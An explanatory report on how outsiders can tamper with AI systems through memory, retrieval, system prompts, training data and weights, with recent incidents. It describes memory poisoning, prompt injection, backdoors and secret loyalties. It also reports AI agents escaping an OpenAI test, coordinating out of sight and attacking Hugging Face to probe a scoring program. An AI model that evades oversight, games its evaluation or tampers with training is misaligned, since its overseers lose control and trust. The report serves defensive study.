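# How outsiders can influence an AI system's training or inputs, and how institutions prevent it

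## What does it take for outsiders to influence an AI system?

A language model's behaviour depends on its training and on the text it reads when it answers. People without permission can try to tamper with either. An AI system has integrity if nobody has changed its model, data or instructions secretly or without authorisation. The idea comes from computer security, but *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a difficulty that AI adds. Security tools can flag an altered line of code in ordinary software, but a model learns its behaviour from examples, so a bad example leaves no altered line to find.

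Suppose a public research institute has a model that only its staff and a few contractors may use. A political group persuades a contractor to share his login. Over a weekend, its members paste three hundred pages of the group's pamphlets into a chat, tell the model that all of it is true, and ask it to remember. On Monday, an economist at the institute who doesn't know about this asks the same model to summarise the arguments about pension reform. Will the model give her the group's view of pensions?

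The break-in is realistic, since outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model from the AI company Anthropic, in 2026. But access doesn't necessarily let intruders change anything. If the institute has only a plain chat window, the economist's answer stays the same.

### Reading is not training

The institute's model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds to any text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, through the model and adjusts the weights when it predicts the text wrongly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model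 further on selected examples, ratings and tasks to shape how it behaves.

Typing into a chat window doesn't train the model. The text enters the context, which is everything the model reads when it produces an answer: instructions, conversation, fetched documents and stored notes. It can change the answers substantially while it is there. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact mathematical description of this effect and shows why it ends when the text leaves the context.

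They take one block of a transformer, the design behind most current models. Its first layer gathers information from the context and hands the result to a second layer with weights W. Let a be the first layer's output when a certain passage is missing, and δ the difference that the passage makes to that output. Reading the passage then has the same effect as leaving it out and replacing W with W + ΔW, where

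ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying out (W + ΔW)a gives W(a + δ), which is what the second layer computes when the passage is present. So while the pamphlets stay in the context, the model behaves as if somebody had slightly retrained it. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the hardware never performs it, and W keeps its old value throughout. Without the passage, δ and ΔW are both zero.

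The economist's conversation starts with a fresh context. The pamphlets are not in it and the weights are Friday's.

Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot released on Twitter in 2016, updated itself in real time from what users told it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists it among the documented cases of real poisoning, reporting that users corrupted it in less than 24 hours and Microsoft took it down. The June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* treats weights that update from everyday use as something current models still generally lack.

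### How text outlasts the conversation

Few institutions run a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, in which the developer combines models with a chat interface, filters, web access and links to other software. Some of these added parts store text and feed it back to the model later.

Memory is the most accessible route. Many assistants save notes about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. The intruders asked the model to remember, so if the feature is on, it may save a note that this user trusts the group on pensions. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes how an assistant can store an instruction from outside as if it were the user's own preference, and still follow it in later conversations that no longer contain the source.

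An attacker can plant a false memory in an AI assistant without a login. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a manipulated document, web page or code repository led assistants to store an invented fact about their user in up to 99.8% of attempts on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi-K2.6. When the system later retrieved such a memory, the assistant took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of evaluations. That range excludes cases in which the planted memory was never retrieved, which are more common in ordinary use. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found weaker effects when the assistant's memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, because the planted memories had to compete with the others for retrieval.

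This matters little to the economist as long as each account has its own memory. The contractor gets the slanted answers when he returns to his desk.

A shared document store is worse for her. Many systems use retrieval, which means the software searches a collection of files, or the web, for passages that match the question and adds them to the context. If the contractor's login allows uploads, the pamphlets can turn up whenever anyone asks about pensions, until someone deletes them. Sentences in the pamphlets may also act as instructions, because, as NIST points out, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Text that an attacker hides in a document for this purpose is called a prompt injection.

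Outsiders could also target the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the software places in the context before the user's message. Adding a sentence that tells the model to treat the group as the best authority on pensions would affect every conversation staff had with it until someone restored the old text. An administrator's login gives access to the system prompt, though a contractor's should not.

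Logs and ratings are a slower route than the others, and the only one that changes the model's weights. Developers often collect feedback after release and keep models up to date through continual fine-tuning (further rounds of training on a finished model), according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The speed varies widely. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, describes a cycle that turns billions of tokens (fragments of words) from user interactions into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, and produces a new version every five hours. If the institute's supplier did the same, the weekend's typing could reach the weights before Monday, though three hundred pages come to perhaps 200,000 tokens, or only 0.02% of a single billion. The typing would not reach the weights at all if the supplier never trains on its customers' conversations, so the institute has to find out whether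 it does.

### Use access and write access

The stolen login gives the group use access, the ability to send the model inputs and read its outputs. Lasting influence requires write access, the ability to change the weights, training data, stored memory or standing instructions. A careful institution grants the two separately, but software can turn use access into write access without anyone deciding that it should. For example, an assistant that saves what it reads gives a little write access to each of its users and to anyone who wrote a page it opens.

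NIST distinguishes four capabilities an outsider might have. Query access means being able to use the model. Resource control means being able to alter documents or web pages that the model will read while it works. Training data control means being able to insert or change training examples, and model control means being able to change the model's weights. Someone without a login can gain both resource control and training data control by publishing on the web.

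| Entry point | Access needed | Who is affected | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation | A login | The people in that conversation | Until the text leaves the context |
| A web page the model retrieves | Control of the page; no login | Users whose questions bring it up | While the page stays up and the system keeps finding it |
| Stored memory | The user's login, or a document the assistant will read | Usually one user | Across later conversations, until someone deletes the note; weaker as other notes pile up |
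| Shared document store | Permission to add or edit files | Users whose questions match the file | Until someone removes the file |
| System prompt | Administrator's rights | Everyone who uses that installation | Until someone restores the old text |
| Ratings and logs | A login, and a supplier that trains on them | Users of later versions | Until further training or a return to an older version undoes it |
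| Post-training data | Usually inside access at the developer or a data supplier | Everyone who uses the resulting model | As long as that model is in service, unless retraining removes it |
| Public text used in pretraining | The ability to publish where developers collect | Everyone who uses models trained on it | As long as those models are in service, unless later training removes it |
| The weights | Inside access to where the developer or host keeps them | Everyone served by that copy | Until someone puts the right weights back |

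Public training text reaches everyone and anyone can write it, but attackers have little control over what happens to it. Banerjee and Aarne call pretraining attacks "spray and pray" because the text may not survive the developer's filters, and may not have the intended effect if it does. Such attacks can still work, and 250 documents were enough in an experiment they cite. Post-training data is much harder to reach, but an insider can study the filters first and write examples that get past them.

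An attacker can replace a model's weights entirely by training a poisoned model elsewhere and swapping it for the real one. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about this than about small direct edits to the weights, because crude edits leave detectable signs, such as a sudden drop in performance compared with the developer's saved copies.

### What attackers could want, and who they are

Security specialists distinguish between a system's integrity, confidentiality and availability. Intruders damage integrity only when they change some part of the system, and much of what the group might do over its weekend would change nothing. Reading the contractor's earlier conversations would breach confidentiality, which is the secrecy of sensitive information. Sending so many requests that the staff cannot get through would damage availability, which is the system's ability to work when people need it.

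NIST's definition is broader. It includes any interference that makes a system produce what the attacker wants, so a single hijacked conversation would qualify. The narrower definition is more useful to the institute because the institute can check whether it applies by comparing weights, data, notes and instructions with the versions it approved.

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks on integrity by their result. Sabotage makes a model less capable, efficient or reliable. Routine performance tests tend to catch it, and Banerjee and Aarne think such attacks are unlikely for now. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, to varying degrees. A model with a systematic ideological bias consistently slants its answers. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, perhaps a phrase or a sign that it is working on government software, and then does what the attacker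 planted, such as writing insecure code. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty schemes on the attacker's behalf in many kinds of situations, without needing a trigger.

They judged that models were not yet capable of this last kind. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models (which anyone can download), and that these loyalties evade audits that look only at a model's answers. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the position paper counts any model that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing it, which is a lower bar than autonomous scheming. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* offers two scales for comparing such models: how broad the conditions are that trigger the behaviour, and how freely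 the model chooses what to do. A simple backdoor is low on both scales and an autonomous schemer is high on both, with many possible cases in between.

The political group in the invented case wants ideological bias, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the least concerning form of subversion because it is the easiest to detect. A general slant appears in many answers, so evaluators can find it by asking the model many politically sensitive questions, whereas a backdoor can stay inactive through every test. Still, they write that a slanted model that every official and citizen relied on could subtly shape policy discussions, intelligence assessments and public opinion. A slant is also hard to remove, because developers struggle to trace it to particular texts among trillions of tokens, and post-training may suppress the obvious part while subtler patterns persist. People also disagree about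 what a neutral answer would be, so any official test of bias is open to political dispute.

The argument that evaluators would detect outside influence is sound for a broad bias in the model's weights, but much weaker for changes made through a contractor's login. An evaluator who questions a fresh copy of the model will not see a bias stored in one account's memory, or one that appears only when a question leads the system to retrieve a particular pamphlet from its document store. Evaluators can also easily miss a bias limited to one topic, such as pensions, if they don't ask about it.

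Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker and put nation-states first. States have money, skilled teams and a record of sabotaging critical technology, though the risk of exposure and retaliation restrains them. Insiders are moderately likely attackers because they have legitimate access and know where monitoring is thin. Executives deserve particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls. Misaligned AI agents, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, might tamper with the training of their successors. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models probably could not do this yet but might soon be able to. Terrorist organisations are moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, because their limited skills push them towards crude poisoning of public data. The list leaves out ordinary criminals because they can make more money from ransomware and theft.

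The group with the borrowed login fits none of the four. It has an insider's password, but it lacks an insider's knowledge and has far less money than a state. Banerjee and Aarne write about threats to US national security, which may be why they don't include a domestic political movement. The group could reach a conversation, one user's memory and perhaps a file in the shared store. To influence the weights, it would have to publish on the open web and hope the text is used for training, or happen to find a supplier that trains on what its users type.

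## How have outsiders got into restricted models and their suppliers?

The best-known case, which began much like the contractor's borrowed login, involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because, in testing, it had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks on them. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and about 40 other organisations, all for defensive security work. A handful of unauthorised outsiders were also using the model on the day it was announced.

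### Two weeks inside Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the intrusion public on 21 April, relying on one unnamed person and on documentation its reporters had seen. The intruders belonged to a private channel on the chat platform Discord whose members search for information about unreleased AI models.

The group that got into Anthropic's model Mythos seems to have needed both a member who already had some access to Anthropic's services and worked for one of its contractors, and the model's web address. Developers usually serve models at web addresses that tend to follow a pattern, so anyone who knows the old addresses can guess the next. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed the address using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers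 had earlier taken from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI companies with training data.

Accounts differ on how much the contractor did. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the contractor's credentials. The Next Web writes more cautiously that the contractor appears to have helped "at least in part". Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the contractor got in first and then opened the model to others. In each version, the guess alone would not have been enough if the server had checked whether the visitor was allowed to use the model. The contractor's permissions were probably wider than the job required.

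Anthropic confirmed only a small part of this. On 22 April it told CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a third-party vendor's environment, meaning the accounts and machines the vendor uses for its work. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had so far detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. The Discord channel, the guessed address and the link to Mercor all come from press reports.

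The group offered screenshots and a live demonstration as proof, according to a Bloomberg description quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model that day, but weak evidence of what they had done with it in the previous two weeks. They said they had built simple websites and had not used it for cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware says they held back to avoid Anthropic's attention, while The Next Web reports that the group described itself as curious. A member also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation, so that claim and the date the access ended are still unconfirmed.

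The group was able to use the model. This was serious because Anthropic had restricted access to it because of what it might write for an attacker. No report describes a change to the model's weights, training data or standing instructions, so other customers were getting the same Mythos Preview on 21 April as they would have without the intrusion.

Anthropic's statement covered its own systems and anything else beyond the vendor's environment, but it did not address what might have happened inside that environment. CBS News describes the vendors as companies that help Anthropic develop its models, and some suppliers of that kind handle test results or training examples. Nothing suggests that the group touched any such material.

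David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access. His point about numbers is persuasive, because even 50 organisations have many employees between them. He also said that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for that, and the group had the advantage of a member on the inside, whereas a foreign agency would have had to find its own.

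### Why suppliers matter

A developer that guards its own machines well can still depend on dozens of companies it doesn't control. These companies hold different things, so what an intruder could change depends on which company they break into.

| Supplier | What it handles | What an intruder with write access there could change |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor that tests or helps develop models | Logins to unreleased models | Test results, and instructions if the login allows it |
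| Training-data company | Examples and ratings for post-training | Examples the developer has not yet collected |
| Maker of a software library | Code that runs inside other companies' systems | Anything the program using the library is allowed to change |
| Host of models and datasets | Files that other developers download | The files themselves |
| Inference provider, which runs models for customers | Prompts, system prompts and a working copy of the weights | The instructions, the answers or that copy of the weights |

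The Mythos intrusion went through a contractor and a training-data company. The training-data company had been breached through an attack on a software library, and the library's makers had probably been breached through an attack on another tool.

### Mercor: copied, or also altered?

Mercor contracts doctors, lawyers, scientists and other specialists to help with the post-training of AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025.

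On 24 March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free package that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. *AI创业新闻* (2026), a news digest, reports findings from several security companies that the attackers probably got in through Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM's makers used to build the package and that the attackers had already compromised. The malicious versions searched a machine for passwords and access keys, included tools for spreading to neighbouring machines, and installed a backdoor in the older software sense of a hidden way back in.

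Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. A second hacking group, Lapsus$, which is known for extortion, claimed responsibility for the breach and posted samples. According to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, the samples included material from Slack, a workplace messaging service, along with support tickets and two videos that seemed to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Tom's Hardware puts the allegedly stolen data at about four terabytes, including job candidates' personal information. Mercor's spokesperson did not comment on whether anyone had accessed customers' or contractors' data.

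Most of the reaction concerned secrecy. Contractors filed five lawsuits, alleging that Mercor could have leaked their addresses and Social Security numbers. Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely, and Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* argues that customers worried most about rivals learning their training methods. Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach* is unusual in suggesting that the hack could have compromised the integrity of the data, though it reports no altered records.

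A stolen key carries its owner's permissions, so the thief could have edited training examples if one of the stolen keys belonged to someone allowed to edit them. For the edits to reach a customer, the examples would have had to be in a batch the customer had not yet downloaded, and to pass any checks the customer ran on delivery. This attack could not have changed anything downloaded before 24 March. These conditions are demanding, but an attacker with the right stolen key could have met them.

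There is no public evidence that anyone tampered with the data Mercor supplied to its customers. That is somewhat reassuring, but less than a lack of evidence of theft would be, because tampering is easier to hide. Lapsus$ makes money by showing people what it has stolen, whereas someone who had added a few hundred slanted examples to a customer's order would have good reason to keep quiet. The customer would find the examples only by comparing the data with an earlier copy that it trusted. Mercor hired outside forensic investigators, but it is not known whether they had such a copy.

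The breach also did harm where nobody had stolen a key. The Discord group first used Mythos Preview exactly two weeks after the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. By most accounts, the group took a naming convention from the leaked material, which few companies would think to treat as a secret.

### Hugging Face: did anyone change the files?

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models and datasets for others to download. An altered file there could end up in many unrelated products, so a break-in raises a more direct concern about tampering than a break-in at Mercor does.

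In July 2026, AI agents got out of a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

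At least some files appeared on Hugging Face as a result. The security company HiddenLayer published a technical breakdown of files that an agent had left in public repositories, the folders where users keep their models and data. Anybody with an account can open a public repository and add files to it, which is a much smaller step than altering someone else's files. The files therefore don't establish that the agents changed an existing model or dataset, and doing so would have been of little use in an attack aimed at a scoring program.

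That does not prove that every file was left alone. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes to each repository, so a developer who noted the exact version of a model before 11 July can check whether the file is still the same, but one who just downloads the latest version has nothing to compare it with. The history would also be less reliable if intruders had reached the underlying storage, where they might replace a file without leaving an entry.

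Banerjee and Aarne judged that AI agents probably could not yet tamper with the training of their successors. The Hugging Face breach is consistent with that judgment, because breaking into a site is easier than preparing data that changes a model in an intended way and getting a developer to train on it. But agents have now broken into a company whose business is storing other people's models and training data, and no human attacker directed them.

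### What the Dragos test found at inference providers

Many organisations send requests to their model through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many inference providers, the companies that run the models. The provider's machines receive the whole context, including the system prompt and any attached documents.

HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, tested what happens to this material. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how he planted canary tokens, which are fake secrets that no legitimate system has any reason to use, in two million prompts. Some were web links that existed nowhere else, and others were keys to accounts with nothing of value in them at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. He put each secret in only one request, to one provider, so when somebody tried one, he could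 tell which prompt had leaked and where he had sent it.

The test ran from July to November 2026 and found signs of compromise at three or more providers. In the worst case, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, intruders took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some of them within hours, and then used them for tens of thousands of requests. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises reporting by Ars Technica, the intruders used those requests to look for stored files and more passwords, to try to switch on AI models at the account holder's expense, and to add users of their own so that they could come back later.

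Some of the stolen prompts came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore infers from this that somebody was copying traffic at the point where it entered the provider's systems. Real customers' requests passed through the same point, so the intruders almost certainly copied those too.

Other leaks involved no break-in. Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and watched which routes led to someone using the secrets they contained. He concluded that some resellers had logged prompts with ordinary tools and passed them to people who then tried the keys. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory also opened the secret links from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", settings meant to stop a provider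 from keeping the text. Some US providers resold that laboratory's models, so a prompt sent to an American company could be read in China.

OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 of its endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, and it said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. Some of the 125 withdrawals were precautions, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

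All of this evidence is about someone reading the data. A canary token gives an alarm when somebody uses a secret, so it wouldn't detect a provider rewriting a customer's system prompt, editing the answers or running a different model from the one advertised. Moore's results can't show whether any of this happened.

These cases make it easier to see how a break-in could let outsiders influence a model's inputs or training. Intruders who copy traffic as it enters a provider's systems can see every customer's instructions, and to change those instructions they would only need to be able to edit the traffic too. Stolen prompts can also contain real keys, some of which open the document stores that feed a model. If the research institute's staff had pasted such a key into a request, the political group could have bought or stolen it and put its pamphlets in the shared collection without borrowing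 the contractor's login. A provider that keeps prompts may also train on them. Moore's links show that the Chinese laboratory's systems processed the prompts for some purpose besides answering them, but not that the laboratory used them for training.

### Stealing weights and changing them

None of these incidents is known to have involved the theft of a leading developer's weights. The closest thing to a test came in October 2026, when researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a summary based on a single source, reports that the researchers saw some sales, personnel and IT data. Anthropic said they had not accessed its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

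If someone did steal the weights, the original model would go on working exactly as before. Call the developer's file of weights W and the thief's copy V. At the moment of the theft V = W. The thief can then train V on any examples he likes, and each step of training makes a small adjustment:

V_new = V_old − ηg

Here g, the gradient, measures how the error on the thief's examples would change if each number in V rose slightly, and η is a small number that sets the step size. W does not appear in the formula, so training V does not change it. After ten thousand steps, the model that uses V may reliably serve the thief's cause, while the developer's customers still get answers from the model that uses W.

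Retraining a model is also far cheaper than building it, because the developer has already paid for the months of pretraining. Researchers who trained secret loyalties into open-weight models started where a thief would, with a finished model on their own machines, but they had downloaded it legally.

The Discord group could not have done any of this with Mythos Preview, because its members saw only the model's answers while the weights stayed on someone else's computers. At most they could have collected many answers and trained a different model to imitate them.

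A stolen and retrained model is therefore harmless to the economist at the institute until she uses it. The thief could offer it as a service, under its real name or a false one, and hope that she signs up. He could also break into the company that runs her model and replace W with V, which is the replacement attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe. Replacing the model requires write access, which the theft did not give him.

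A stolen copy would still help him prepare. He could test thousands of misleading documents on V in private, and any that worked would probably work on the original too, provided the surrounding software was similar. He could also train V on different batches of poisoned examples to find which had the effect he wanted, then try to plant the best with a supplier. The developer would see no sign of this in its own model, because the weights would still match the version it had approved.

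## Does giving a model ideological material change its answers, and does the change last?

The political group in the invented case has a borrowed login and three hundred pages of pamphlets, but no copy of the model's weights. Its influence depends first on how much the pamphlets change the model's answers while they are in the context.

### How far answers move

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, ran the experiment closest to the group's weekend. They asked a model a question, gave it a task, and then repeated the question with the task still in its context. In some tasks, two models discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that a cautious model might refuse, either by debating each other or by one trying to persuade the other over ten rounds. In the other tasks, a single model read up to 80,000 words of conservative or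 progressive writing, or researched the same subjects on the web, and then answered 51 survey questions about topics such as gun control and abortion.

The table gives the percentage of answers that changed sides.

| Model | After a debate | After persuasion with facts | After reading | After web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
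| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

The reading column is the best guide to what the group could expect, because pasting in pamphlets is more like assigned reading than a debate. The models' views generally moved towards the politics of the text. Conservative writing moved them further than progressive writing, probably because most of the models' first answers were progressive, so more answers could change in the conservative direction. Longer conservative texts had larger effects, whereas progressive texts tended to work early or not at all. Web research changed views less than reading did, and Geng and colleagues noticed that the research software often kept only short excerpts and summaries of what it found.

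An answer can change sides by moving only slightly across the middle. To measure the distance, Geng and colleagues also asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and calculated

movement = s × (rating after − rating before)

where s is +1 if the first rating was below 50 and −1 if it was above. A model that goes from 30 to 60 scores +30. One that goes from 70 to 80 scores −10, because it has hardened in its original view. After debates GPT-5 averaged +29 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged +19. Those are large movements, though well short of exchanging one firm conviction for its opposite.

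The percentages for debate and persuasion probably overstate how easily a model changes its answer to an ordinary question. Geng and colleagues picked safety requests on which the models already disagreed, and a model asked the same finely balanced dilemma twice may give different answers even without debate or persuasion in between. All six models date from 2025, and they differ so much from one another that a newer model may not behave like any of them.

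The model's actions changed as well as its stated opinions. Some tests required it to choose an action that implied a view, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies something about veganism. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's choices changed in 40% of cases and its stated answers in 25%. In longer attempts at persuasion, stated views shifted mostly in the early rounds, while choices kept changing. If the institute lets its assistant carry out tasks, asking the assistant for its opinions may therefore miss part of the drift.

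*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) tested how four open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families respond to political argument. In nearly 150,000 five-turn conversations, simulated users with assigned politics argued with the models about the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a political questionnaire. The researchers recorded how often a model accepted or amplified the user's argument, which it could do without changing sides on the statement. When users defended progressive positions, the rate rose from 40% on the first turn to 68% on the fifth. For conservative positions, it rose from 7% to 27%.

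Persistence increased acceptance of both progressive and conservative arguments, but after five turns the conservative arguments were still accepted less often than the progressive ones had been at the start. The reasons users gave also mattered. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it is overreach by the state. Left-wing users defending conservative positions won acceptance in 37% of final turns, compared with 11% for radical-right users defending the same positions.

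Arguments by real people were less persuasive than those of simulated users. Elbouanani and colleagues replayed 5,376 debates from the website Debate.org, and the models challenged the user in 63% of their final replies and accepted or amplified the argument in only 21%. The simulated users had instructions to keep pressing their case, while the people on Debate.org had been addressing another person and often moved on to a new point. A pamphlet pasted into a chat provides no follow-up arguments either, so the group would probably have more influence by staying to argue than by pasting it and leaving.

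### Changed belief, role-play or agreement

On 13 January 2026, the American political writer Curtis Yarvin published a post called "Redpilling Claude" in his newsletter, Gray Mirror. In internet slang, to redpill someone is to convert them to a view, usually right-wing, that mainstream opinion supposedly hides. *In Defense of Mencius Moldbug* (2026), a blog post whose title uses Yarvin's old pen name, describes the exercise as an attempt to persuade Anthropic's model, Claude, to abandon certain framings and explore others, and sums up the charge against Yarvin as having changed Claude's mind.

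Researchers can't tell from a transcript alone whether someone has changed what a model treats as true. A model that had come to accept Yarvin's claims might write the same replies as one playing a part invited by the conversation, or one agreeing with the user. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to vary who is speaking, push back on the answers or look inside the model.

Models' tendency to agree with the user certainly accounts for some of the change in their answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten contentious topics in the politics of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some pairs of questions differed only in a contested term, such as "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented migrants". Changing the term reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed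 ones. In another part of the study, they kept the question the same and added a short biography of the user. In every model with enough data to judge, the answers became more liberal when the biography described a liberal and more conservative when it described a conservative.

Nobody in that study tried to persuade the models of anything. A long political conversation contains a lot of loaded vocabulary and hints about the user's views, so some of the shift in a model's answers that looks like persuasion may be a reaction to those cues.

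Elbouanani and colleagues tested the limits of this explanation by putting a left-wing and a right-wing opponent into one conversation. The left-wing users kept their advantage, which should have disappeared if the models merely agreed with whoever was speaking. In the replayed Debate.org contests, the models preferred the left-wing participant in 61% of comparisons and the right-wing participant in 33%. The models evidently have leanings of their own. The test does not explain why acceptance rose over five turns, however. Because it rose for nearly every kind of user, growing accommodation remains a plausible reason.

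Assigning a model a role also has a strong effect on its answers. According to *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models told to act as a neutral social media user generally did not endorse messages containing persuasion techniques, but instructions to act as a left-wing or right-wing user polarised their endorsements.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examined the internal activity of models playing a role. The models played historical characters, such as Charles Darwin in 1882, who would have believed things now known to be false, such as that an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether carries light. The researchers used a truth probe, a simple statistical classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. An instruction to play Darwin was enough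 to make the model identify itself as Darwin every time, but the probe still scored his false beliefs close to other falsehoods.

The researchers also had the model assert one of the character's false beliefs and then replied that many experts disagreed. Even after extra training on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B stood by such claims only 14% of the time. Models given only instructions or examples in the context stood by them even less often. The model often withdrew the claim while continuing to speak as the character.

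Users can do an easy but rough check of whether a model is committed to a claim by telling it that "many experts disagree." A model that backs down was probably not committed, but the same trained models also gave up about a third of the true statements they had made. Some kinds of training produced much firmer commitment. After training on bad medical advice, which can make a model broadly malicious, Llama defended false claims 56% of the time, and the probe scored those claims as noticeably more true.

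Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found more internal movement than Sturgeon and colleagues did, without any training. Working mainly with Google's Gemma 3, they fitted a similar probe, φ, which scores how factual an answer looks inside the model. For a set of questions they calculated

margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

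A positive margin means the probe scores the true answers as more factual than the false ones. The researchers then replayed conversations in which a model gradually came to claim it was conscious, or described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The margin for basic science questions stayed positive throughout, but for questions about the subject of the conversation it turned negative, meaning the probe scored the false answers as more factual.

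Three details count against reading this result as a change of belief, though it looks like one, at least on the topic under discussion. The margin also flipped when the replayed conversation came from a different model, so Gemma had not reasoned its way to the new position. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. And when Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the internal scores swung back and forth as the two sides took turns, which a belief would not normally do. Lampinen and colleagues consider their results consistent with a model playing whatever role the conversation suggests.

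The two studies of internal activity still disagree about how deep the effect goes. They used different models and material, and a long conversation about a disputed subject may affect a model more deeply than an instruction to be Darwin. Both studies also warn that a probe may be tracking something other than truth. Together, though, the experiments are much more consistent with a model adapting to its current conversation than with one that has adopted a new ideology. The distinction makes little practical difference to the person in that conversation, because a slanted summary reads the same either way and the model may act on it.

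### What happens when the conversation ends

Geng and colleagues asked their second round of questions straight after the task, so their results do not show how long a shift would last if the conversation moved on to other topics. The swings that Lampinen and colleagues saw suggest that later text can reverse the effect of earlier text. Starting a new conversation removes the effect completely, so Yarvin's next chat would have begun with an unchanged Claude unless a memory feature carried something over.

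If a supplier trains its model on customers' conversations and ratings, part of the effect could slowly become permanent. Otherwise, the material has to enter the context again each time, through a document the assistant opens, a shared collection of files or the assistant's own notes.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Suppose the economist asks her assistant to summarise a web page on pension reform. If the group controls the page, it can plant a prompt injection there, such as an instruction to describe the group as the leading authority on pensions. The injection works only if the assistant opens the page, either from a link someone supplied or through a web search.

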